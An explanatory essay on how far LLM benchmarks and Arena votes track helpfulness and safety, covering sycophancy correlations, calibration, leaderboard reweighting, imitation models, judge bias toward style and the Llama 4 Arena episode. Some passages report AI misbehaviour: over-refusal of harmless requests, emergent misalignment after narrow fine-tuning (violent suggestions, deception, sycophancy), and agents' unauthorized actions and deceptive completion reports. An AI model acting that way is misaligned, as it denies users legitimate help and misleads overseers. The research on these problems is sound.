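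Capability had a correlation of 0.787 with MT-Bench and −0.668 with the sycophancy test, on which a higher score means less sycophancy. The correlation between MT-Bench and the sycophancy test must then be between −0.98 and −0.07. Assuming both tests covered all 26 models, those with higher MT-Bench scores tended to be more sycophantic. For Arena, which did not list all the models, the same calculation gives a range from −1.00 to 0.17, so the correlation was probably negative but could have been positive.

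The range for MT-Bench and HarmBench's direct requests is −0.75 to 0.46, too wide to show whether models with better ratings were more or less likely to carry out harmful requests. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures safety more broadly, by testing how readily models acting as agents turn to dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and Arena rating.

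The two conclusions are compatible. Benchmark scores and votes can both be reasonable guides to helpfulness while being only weakly, or even negatively, correlated with harmlessness.

### Why a correlation across models can miss the effect of training

A developer cannot tell from either conclusion what a particular training step will do. Ren and colleagues calculated their main correlations only across finished chat models, so these correlations, like those for Llama 2, would be the same if chat tuning had added a fixed amount to every model's safety score. Tuning raised TruthfulQA scores in all four of the early comparisons between base and chat models, so the benchmark's correlation of 0.812 with capability does not show that only a more capable model can do better on it.

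Ren and colleagues give an example of the same problem in the Brier score, a measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches what happens. For answers that are simply right or wrong, it splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

A lower Brier score is better. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, so the calibration part of its score is 0 and its total is 0.24. A stronger model that is right 90 per cent of the time but always states 99 per cent confidence has a calibration part of 0.0081 and a total of 0.0081 + 0.09, or about 0.10. The overconfident model gets the better score because it is more accurate.

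Across the chat models, Brier scores on MMLU (reversed so that higher is better) had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, so they mostly measured accuracy and can mislead when used to compare calibration across models. They can work well for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model without changing its answers, because accuracy stays the same and any difference in score comes from calibration.

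A measure based only on the first part, RMS calibration error, had a correlation of just 0.201 with accuracy among the chat models and 0.025 among the base models. These correlations don't measure the effect of tuning. Ren and colleagues compared the two groups and found that calibration error was 11.5 per cent higher on average in the chat models. OpenAI had also found that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after tuning.

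They acknowledge that researchers could solve the problem by holding the model constant, but argue that people tend to ignore such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. They prefer safety measures designed to be separate from capability. This is sensible advice for public rankings, but judging a training step still requires comparing the same model with and without that step.

### Emergent misalignment with little change in benchmark scores

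Experiments on emergent misalignment make that comparison for harmlessness. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model starts to behave badly in many areas after fine-tuning on one narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including suggestions of violence as a way to make money quickly.

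Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured both misalignment and capability in the same models. They fine-tuned eight open chat models separately on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, such as incorrect financial advice. They then tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content, leaving out questions on the subject of the training data. Two LLM judges marked the answers. For each behaviour, the team calculated

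shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

For example, if bad answers rise from 20 to 60 per cent, the shift is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The capability figure is the average change on three automatically marked benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (science questions), GSM8K and IF-Eval. All figures below are averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Misalignment shift, all behaviours | Shift in dangerous content | Capability change (points) |
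|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.643 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.275 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.172 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.083 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.105 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.088 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.032 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

In six of the eight models, capability changed by less than 2 points. Four of those six still became clearly more misaligned, and three of the four scored slightly higher on the benchmarks than before. A developer who looked only at these benchmark scores would have seen no sign that Qwen3 8B or Gemma 3 12B had become more misaligned. For 12 of the datasets, the team also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no shift, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the misalignment.

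The researchers excluded incoherent answers before calculating misalignment, so the scores don't reflect the drop of 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3 8B's share of coherent answers. They trained each model only once on each dataset, and the averages could hide gains on some datasets and losses on others. Qwen3.8 27B may have been less affected because the fine-tuning method could act on only part of its unusual architecture.

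The training data in these experiments was chosen to cause harm, whereas developers choose preference data to improve a model. The results therefore show that a model can become much less harmless while its benchmark scores stay steady, but not how often this happens in ordinary development.

### Refusing harmless requests

A safety score can also rise because a model has become less useful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains that researchers usually define safety as refusing harmful questions. By that definition, a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. For example, someone who asks how to kill a frozen program might get a warning about violence.

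Desai and colleagues measured how often models refused harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones, and found that the two rates were strongly correlated. A developer who picks the model that refuses the most harmful requests is therefore likely to get one that also refuses more legitimate requests. The two Apertus models came to refuse more harmless requests during training, while their AlpacaEval scores kept rising.

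Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

About 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe has a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.69. This F1 is higher than that of five of the 21 models tested. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labelled 97 per cent of the harmless records safe, but its F1 was only 0.702 because it missed more of the unsafe ones.

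A model can also appear safe because it is incapable. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each task they complete, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest of 18 models on GPQA, had the best AgentHarm safety score, 0.89. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4 per cent of the harmless records as harmless.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions in Desai and colleagues' tests, which counted each refusal as a wrong answer. The score therefore doesn't show whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or has it and refuses to share it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* notes that some recent tests also reward safe answers for being helpful, for example by explaining why the model can't do what the user asked.

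## Reweighting the Open LLM Leaderboard to match preferences

Ren and colleagues' capability score gives each benchmark a weight, chosen to make the models' totals differ as much as possible. Researchers can instead choose weights that make the totals rank models as a measure of preference does. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, with a separate weight for every question. If a plain average of benchmark scores tracks preferences poorly, their method helps show whether the problem is the questions or the averaging.

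### 4,576 models and a simulated preference ranking

The data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that records each model's result on every question. It covers 4,576 models, from under 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, and six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA, IF-Eval, BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. Removing models with missing answers left 4,364.

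No set of human judgements covers so many models, so the team simulated one with reward models. The main reward model, ArmoRM, scores several qualities separately. Its helpfulness score approximates human ratings, and its honesty score approximates ratings by GPT-4. The team used ArmoRM to score each model's answers to the 541 IF-Eval prompts, then ranked the models by those scores. To avoid using the same prompts on both sides of the comparison, they excluded IF-Eval from the benchmark they were reweighting, which left 21,065 questions.

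In the hardest test, the team learned the weights from 3,852 models with fewer than 70 billion parameters and used those weights to rank 142 larger models. This is a much stronger test than predicting one Llama 2 model's ratings from the other three.

### How the method learns the weights

Let xᵢₘ be 1 if model i answers question m correctly and 0 if it does not, and let wₘ be that question's weight. The model's score is

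sᵢ = w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + w₃xᵢ₃ + ...

A plain average gives every question the same weight. To find better weights, the method takes every pair of models in which the target ranking puts model i above model j and calculates a penalty:

penalty = log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

The penalty shrinks as the preferred model's lead in score grows. It is 0.13 when the preferred model leads by 2, 0.69 when the two models are level, and 2.13 when the preferred model trails by 2. Each penalty is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that i beats j. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the sum of the penalties.

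Suppose model A answers questions 1 and 2 correctly, model B answers only question 3 correctly, and the target ranking prefers B. Each training step raises the weight of question 3 and lowers the other two by

step size × 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)).

With a step size of 0.1 and equal starting weights, the first step changes each weight by 0.058. Later steps are slightly smaller because the ranking is less wrong. Three steps are enough to reverse the order of the models:

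| | Model A | Model B | Starting weight | Weight after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right | wrong | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Question 2 | right | wrong | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Question 3 | wrong | right | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| **Score of A** | | | **0.67** | **0.34** |
| **Score of B** | | | **0.33** | **0.50** |

Neither model has changed any answer. A question that both models got right, or both got wrong, would have kept its weight.

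Weights fitted to only one pair would memorise its result. The 3,852 training models form about 7.4 million pairs, so a question gains a large weight only if it separates preferred models from less preferred ones across many pairs. Even so, there are more weights than training models, so the weights can be judged only by how well they rank new models.

### How far reweighting closed the gap

The table shows Spearman correlations with the target ranking among the 142 largest models. The "best single task" is whichever of the leaderboard's 52 remaining tasks, such as MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, matched the target most closely.

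| Target ranking | Plain average | Best single task | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 0.154 | 0.492 | 0.707 |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 0.199 | 0.536 | 0.706 |
| Honesty (DPA, another reward model) | 0.188 | 0.490 | 0.659 |
| Helpfulness (a reward model built on GPT-2) | 0.044 | 0.306 | 0.333 |
| Verbosity (ArmoRM) | 0.104 | 0.355 | −0.037 |

The plain average barely predicts how these models rank on helpfulness. Its correlation is 0.154 with a margin of error of 0.165, so the true figure could be zero. When two of the models are compared, the one with the higher average is also the one ArmoRM rates as more helpful 54 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. Applying the learned weights to the same answers raises this to 78 per cent. The benchmarks therefore contain much information about this measure of preference that the average discards.

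Using the best single task instead of the average accounts for about 60 per cent of the improvement in the helpfulness correlation. A developer who wants a simple guide to preferences could therefore gain a lot by choosing the right task.

Reweighting worked poorly for the GPT-2 reward model's ranking, where it barely beat the best single task, and for verbosity, where it did worse than the plain average. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that their method needs benchmarks that already have some positive correlation with the target. But the GPT-2 ranking was not simply random, since the learned weights reached correlations of 0.76 to 0.80 with it when the team held out models of all sizes at random. The difficulty was in applying weights learned from smaller models to the largest ones.

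How well the plain average matches preferences also depends on which reward model stands in for people. The team tested four other reward models, using answers to precalculus problems instead of the IF-Eval answers. Among the largest language models, the plain average's correlation with these reward models' rankings ranged from −0.05 to 0.32. With the learned weights, the correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.65.

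### What the weights pick up

An experiment with a different target suggests that the heavily weighted questions may not test anything like helpfulness. The team reweighted questions from six other tasks to try to reproduce the models' ranking on MMLU-Pro's physics questions. Only one of those tasks, a set of geometry problems, was clearly related to physics. Several geometry problems got weights of zero, while a puzzle about where a teacher would look for a lost gradebook and a request for a rap got two of the highest weights. Reweighting two of the unrelated tasks, one about sports and one about tracking shuffled objects, raised their combined correlation with the physics ranking from about 0.15 to 0.48.

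A question can therefore get a large weight because the models that answer it correctly share some other quality, possibly chat tuning. The leaderboard includes both base and chat models, and reward models probably score base models' answers badly. The weights may partly favor questions whose answers indicate how a model was tuned. This would also help explain why the plain average does so badly among the largest models, which may have similar knowledge but very different tuning.

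Some questions have negative weights, so answering them wrong raises the score. Gutierrez and colleagues allow this because questions that preferred models tend to get wrong also help predict the ranking, and forbidding negative weights made the results worse. Negative weights do no harm when the score is used to predict how people will rate a finished model, but they would make it a poor training goal, since a developer could raise the score by teaching the model to fail certain questions.

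The method also needs about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions unless there is a way to choose the most informative ones. Weights learned only from models with under 1 billion parameters ranked larger models no better than chance. Groups of 20 or fewer models were usually enough, but the team found those groups by trying many and seeing which worked best on the models to be ranked. They looked for a way to choose a good group in advance, by model family or generation, but did not find one. Questions were easier to cut, as existing methods for shortening benchmarks reduced the number to 1,500 with little or no loss.

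### The target ranking is the weak point

Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may miss much of the variety in what people want. The reward models also scored answers to unusual prompts, such as IF-Eval's requests for a rap without the words "Yo", "check" and "peace" and for 100 random names in capital letters. A model has little opportunity to be honest or dishonest in a list of random names. The honesty ranking probably reflects the general quality of the answers, which would explain why ArmoRM's results for honesty and helpfulness are almost identical.

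The method also needs a reliable preference ranking to learn from, and the paper concedes that anyone who already has one may not need a new benchmark. The weights could still save money by ranking models released later without new ratings. They would have to be learned again if preferences changed or if new models no longer resembled the old ones.

### Comparing benchmarks with Arena votes

Studies that use human votes avoid the problem of simulated preferences but cover far fewer models. *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared several tests with Arena's ratings for English prompts. It used nine models from different families in Arena's top 30, including GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B.

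| Test | Spearman correlation with Arena |
|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard (earlier version) | −0.15 |
| GPQA | 0.37 |
| MMLU | 0.56 |
| AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | 0.83 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.86 |
| Auto-Arena | 0.92 |

In Auto-Arena, the team's own test, two models debate a question and a panel of other models picks the winner. All four tests with LLM judges follow the votes much more closely than the three that check answers against a key.

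The exact figures are not very reliable. With nine models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so MMLU's 0.56 could be due to chance. Some rows also seem to use fewer than nine models. The Open LLM Leaderboard ranks only open models, and three of the nine are not open, so the negative correlation uses at most six. Without ties, MT-Bench's correlation of 0.8286 (rounded to 0.83) is possible with six models but not with nine. The table supports a broad difference between two kinds of test, but it does not show that the Open LLM Leaderboard ranks models backwards.

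A test with an answer key can match human preferences much better if its questions resemble what people ask. In *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to find questions people had written on the web, and collected about 2 million. They matched each question in a sample of these with the most similar one in a pool of existing benchmarks, including MMLU, TriviaQA and GSM8K. The resulting test of 4,000 questions with known answers had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with Arena, and a harder version with 1,000 of the questions reached 0.96.

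MixEval also reweights benchmarks, by giving most of their questions a weight of zero. Unlike Gutierrez and colleagues, its team chose the questions without fitting them to any preference ranking, so the high correlation cannot come from overfitting to one. Mixing questions at random from the same benchmarks gave a much lower correlation. Even within BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, those that matched web queries tracked Arena votes far more closely than the full set, which had a correlation of only 0.37.

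Ni and colleagues found lower correlations for most other benchmarks, including 0.78 for GSM8K, 0.50 for MATH and 0.28 for MBPP, a programming test. These correlations came from public leaderboards that covered different sets of models, with fewer than 15 in common for some pairs, so they may differ partly because each includes different models.

The team also tested the base versions of several chat models on MixEval and found a correlation of 0.95 between the base and chat scores. They suggest that people may care more about abilities from pretraining than about anything added later. The correlation does not support this, because both sets of scores come from the benchmark and nobody voted on the base models.

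### Why correlations fall among similar models

The choice of models affects the correlation a study finds as much as the choice of test does. When the models differ less from one another, the correlation usually falls, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

Suppose benchmark scores and vote ratings have a correlation of 0.8 across all models. The benchmark then accounts for 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the variance in ratings. The other 36 per cent comes from things it does not measure, such as tone and formatting. Now take a group whose benchmark scores spread only 0.3 times as widely. Variance depends on the square of the spread, so the benchmark's part shrinks to 0.64 × 0.3², or 0.058, while the other part stays at 0.36. The benchmark now accounts for 0.058 / 0.418, or about 14 per cent of the variance, and the correlation is the square root of that, 0.37. In general,

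new correlation = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

where r is the original correlation and u is the new spread divided by the old one. The formula assumes a straight-line relation with the same amount of scatter everywhere.

The MixEval scores show the effect in real models. Across the 34 chat models that had both a score on the hard version and an Arena rating in May 2024, the Pearson correlation between the two is 0.98. These models range from MPT-7B-Chat, with a score of 23.8 per cent and a rating of 927, to GPT-4o, with 64.7 per cent and 1287. Among the 12 models that scored between 40 and 50 per cent, the correlation is only 0.46, which is not statistically significant. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku scored almost the same, 43.0 and 42.8 per cent, but Haiku's rating is 76 points higher, so it should win about 61 per cent of the votes between them.

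Range restriction probably also explains part of why the plain average failed in Gutierrez and colleagues' main test. The average correlated with ArmoRM's helpfulness ranking at 0.50 to 0.61 when they held out models of every size at random, but at only 0.15 among the largest models. Range restriction could explain the whole drop only if the largest models' scores were spread about a quarter as widely as those of all models. Differences in tuning may explain the rest.

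The correlation across all models is relevant to someone choosing between a very small model and a leading one, and almost any benchmark is good enough for that choice. Most people choose among models of similar quality, where benchmark scores are a much weaker guide to which one they will prefer.

### Multilingual benchmarks and thinking models

Range restriction moves a correlation towards zero but cannot by itself make it negative. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found slightly negative correlations between Arena ratings and two benchmarks that developers use to show multilingual progress. They deliberately chose models of a similar standard: Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each with and without extended reasoning before answering. The Spearman correlation was −0.09 for MT-AIME24, a translated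 mathematics competition, and −0.26 for INCLUDE, a set of questions about regional knowledge.

With six models, both figures are indistinguishable from zero. Comparing the models within each pair is more informative. The thinking versions scored far higher than the others on both benchmarks, but voters often did not prefer them. Similarly, DeepSeek's Dev2 barely improved on Dev1 in preference tests after reasoning training.

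Skorobogat and colleagues argue that MT-AIME24 and INCLUDE mostly measure mathematics and factual knowledge. MT-AIME24 scores correlated at 0.94 with those on an English mathematics test, and INCLUDE scores correlated at 0.83 with those on MMLU-Pro. When the researchers classified the mistakes of Qwen's thinking version on MT-AIME24, every mistake in French, Russian and Thai came from faulty reasoning, not from misunderstanding the question. The models also did nearly all their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question.

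In the team's own test, a model translates a passage into another language and back, and an LLM judge checks how much of the meaning survived. The test's correlation with Arena across six models was 0.94, which means the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent models. A match that good would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The test needs no human translations, and it measures something voters can notice in an answer.

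### The leading models in late 2026

In autumn 2026, the ratings of the leading models were too close for a correlation among them to mean much. Arena listed the top text models at each price, and the four most expensive were Claude Fable 5 at 1506, Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505, Muse Spark 1.2 at 1500 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 1493. Fable 5 costs 13 times as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash but should win only about 52 per cent of the votes between them.

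The other rated models on the list go down to 1274, and the spread of the top four's ratings is only 0.06 times that of the whole list. By the formula for range restriction, a benchmark with a correlation of 0.95 across the list would be expected to have a correlation of only about 0.18 among those four. With only four models, chance would easily hide a correlation that weak.

Benchmark totals are also close at the top. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a widely used index that combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)* sorts models by this index. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the model held the top two places on that leaderboard, scoring 63.1 at its maximum reasoning effort and 62.5 at the setting below. Comparing the index with Arena therefore requires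 matching effort settings as well as model names.

The votes also changed during the year. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since May 2026 the ratings have included votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site turns into two-model comparisons. The prompts in these chats are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Arena found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, and it now corrects for both biases. Question weights fitted to the older votes would therefore be matched to a slightly different ranking from the current one.

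In October, Arena added a separate Alignment Index based on real sessions with AI agents. It tracks faults such as unauthorized actions and deceptive reports of finished work, which a voter comparing two chat answers is unlikely to see.

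## Imitation models and Llama 4: what raters' votes can miss

Researchers who check a benchmark against Arena treat its votes as the standard, but votes can mislead too. In 2023, crowdworkers rated some small open models about as highly as ChatGPT, although the models' answers were far less factually accurate. In April 2025, Meta took second place on Arena with a version of Llama 4 that the public could not download.

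### Copying ChatGPT's answers

In early 2023, several groups tried to build cheap rivals to ChatGPT by fine-tuning open models on its answers, a method known as model imitation. The makers of Vicuna, one such model, claimed that it reached 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained their own imitation models to test such claims.

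They collected about 50,000 English conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. They used this data to fine-tune GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA, varying the amount up to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the fine-tuned models with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts. The workers saw two unlabelled answers and picked the better one or called them equal.

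The crowdworkers rated about 70 per cent of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. This figure includes ties, so it is not a win rate. Two equally good models would each get 70 per cent if raters called 40 per cent of the pairs equal and split the rest evenly. The figure is therefore consistent with rough parity, which was still surprising for a model with 13 billion parameters.

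But the copies did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, on the benchmarks MMLU, HumanEval (a programming test) and Natural Questions (factual questions that people had typed into Google). Adding more imitation data didn't help. The team also trained a second set of copies on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions that each model answered correctly, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

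| Training data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

The broad mix lowered both scores, while the narrow set closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA-13B and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying one skill is feasible but copying all of ChatGPT's abilities would take an enormous amount of data.

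Some of these changes may be due to format. The test counts an answer as right only if it exactly matches a stored one, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose marks for facts it knows. The 6,000 short answers would have taught a model to reply briefly. Format is a less likely explanation for the flat results on MMLU, where a model only has to choose a letter.

The flat MMLU scores conflict with the 12-point gain of the smaller Vicuna, which had similar training data. Some of the difference may be because Vicuna was trained on its data three times and the Berkeley team's models only once. So imitation can raise benchmark scores, but even the best Vicuna stayed far below GPT-3.5 on MMLU.

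Using a larger base model improved both the ratings and the benchmark scores. The two diverged only when the team trained a given base model to imitate ChatGPT. Most of the improvement in ratings came from the first small batches of data, and then the ratings levelled off.

### Why raters missed the errors

The imitation models learned ChatGPT's style very quickly. Gudibande and colleagues compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. They also had ChatGPT answer each prompt a second time to measure how similar its own two answers were.

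| Similarity to ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA | Copy, 20 million tokens | Copy, 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone (all answers, judged by GPT-4) | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

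One prompt was a question about how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. ChatGPT and the copy both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the copy's was completely wrong. A rater can see within seconds that an answer is fluent and well organised, but finding the copy's errors takes either knowledge of the subject or a good deal of reading, which crowdworkers paid by the task have little reason to do.

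The ratings also missed the copies' poor programming, because the team left out programming questions, which crowdworkers could not check reliably. Meta's human tests of Llama 2 left out programming questions too. When the team used GPT-4 as a judge, its ratings showed the same trends as the crowdworkers' but favoured ChatGPT slightly more.

The raters were partly right, because the copies stayed on task where the base models often ignored the request. The copies also became less toxic as they trained on more data, because they learned from ChatGPT to decline some requests. A developer who looked only at MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions would have missed these gains in helpfulness and harmlessness.

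Gudibande and colleagues recommend using expert raters and harder prompts. Since November 2025, Arena has had a separate ranking for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5 per cent of the total. These prompts are harder, but the voters are still the people who asked the questions, and they may have asked because they did not know the answers.

### How an LLM judge weighs tone against truth

An LLM judge knows more than most crowdworkers, so it might punish errors more heavily. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Style Outweighs Substance* by damaging a model's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts in several ways and having GPT-4o-mini judge them again. For one version, they changed an important fact in every answer, such as by turning "always" into "never". For the others, they had a language model rewrite the answers without changing any facts.

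| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

An original score of 50 would fall to 43.5 with the errors and to 2 with the sarcasm. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because an error affects one statement while sarcasm affects every sentence. Compression may also remove useful detail, so part of that penalty could be deserved. Even so, a 13 per cent fall is a small penalty for a fault as serious as a wrong fact in every answer.

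Feuer and colleagues also asked four LLM judges to rate answers on five qualities as well as overall. Across the models they tested, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.73 with safety. They conclude that judges give style the most weight. But the same judge gave all the ratings, and a correlation that close to 1 may mean that its style score simply repeated its overall rating. The damaged answers are better evidence because the researchers controlled what changed in them.

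In the same paper, Feuer and colleagues tested three versions of Llama 3 8B before and after preference tuning. The versions had already had supervised fine-tuning on different datasets. The tests used 19 benchmarks with known answers, grouped into world knowledge, instruction-following and safety.

| Fine-tuning dataset | World knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
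| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The losses in world knowledge are small but larger than the margin of error, while the changes in instruction-following could all be chance. The Magpie model's Arena-Hard score more than doubled, from 18.0 to 40.8, and its safety score also rose clearly. A reader who saw only the Arena-Hard scores could not tell that the model had become safer or lost a little knowledge. All three comparisons used the same preference data and the same small base model. Preference tuning improved knowledge scores for the larger Apertus model, so it does not always lower them.

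### What Meta submitted to Arena

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. The launch announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *llama 4*, gave Maverick's Arena rating as 1417 and attributed it to "an experimental chat version". According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, this put the model in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the version people could download was a different one.

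The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* describes several testers who soon found that Maverick did much worse on other platforms than its Arena rating suggested, even with the system prompt that Meta recommended. Within days, Arena issued a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, saying Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the version on Arena's site to appeal to human voters. Arena also published more than 2,000 of its contests and added the released version to the site. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the released version was in 32nd place by 11 April.

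heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. But nothing with the result told readers that it did not apply to the free model. Meta said that it experiments with many variants and that this one was optimised for chat.

The two versions of Maverick were 30 places apart, which shows how much tuning for conversation can change a rating. The gap is weaker evidence that they differed in capability, because neither Meta nor Arena appears to have published benchmark scores for the experimental version. Whether that version was as capable as the released one or less so, a developer choosing a model in the first week of April would have been misled, because the rating was for a version Meta had not released.

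### The best of 27 variants

A few weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena in March 2025, before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the site's ranking for questions about images. Google had 10 between January and March. Arena showed developers the results and did not require them to publish every score, so a developer could test many variants and release the best. Most of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena, and they disclose this interest.

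Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good. Each measured rating is the true rating plus some luck, and the highest score tends to belong to the luckiest variant. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of 27 equal variants scores on average 2.0 standard errors above its true rating.

For a model that meets opponents of about its own strength, the standard error of an Arena rating after *n* votes is roughly

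(400 / ln 10) × 2 / √n, or 347 / √n.

That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The table gives the average gain from luck alone.

| Variants tested | Gain in standard errors | Points, 1,000 votes each | Points, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Ties make real ratings slightly more precise than the formula assumes.

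*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much higher figures, but they conflict. It says in one place that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Both figures come from a simulation, and LMArena correctly objects that the result depends on how widely the researchers chose to spread the variants' ratings.

The Cohere team also ran a real test by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that this difference is within the margin of error. But the selection effect comes from such differences, because a developer who can publish either score will publish the higher one.

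In that test, a difference of 17 points equaled five places. At the same spacing, luck in picking the top scorer of 27 variants would raise a model by about four to six places, far fewer than the 30 that separated the two versions of Maverick. Most of that gap must have come from a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions.

Real differences between variants also make selection more powerful. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error is 11 points. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²), or about 23, and the winner will score about 46 points above the average variant. About 35 of those points are real and 11 are luck. New votes after the release will lower the winner's rating by about 11 points, leaving the real advantage of about 35.

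LMArena sees this as a benefit because the site helps developers find their best models. That is fair if "best" means most popular with Arena's voters. But if the variants differ mainly in tone and formatting, the developer has selected for tone and formatting, and collecting more votes won't reveal that.

### Training on Arena's conversations

Developers can also use Arena's conversations as training data. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) says that Google had already fine-tuned its Gemma models on chats from the site to raise their ratings. Companies that host their own models see every prompt that Arena sends them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data.

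Old prompts are useful because people repeat themselves. In the Cohere team's sample, 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To measure how useful the data is, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model three times, with the same number of training steps but different shares of Arena conversations. The rest of the data came from Cohere's collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

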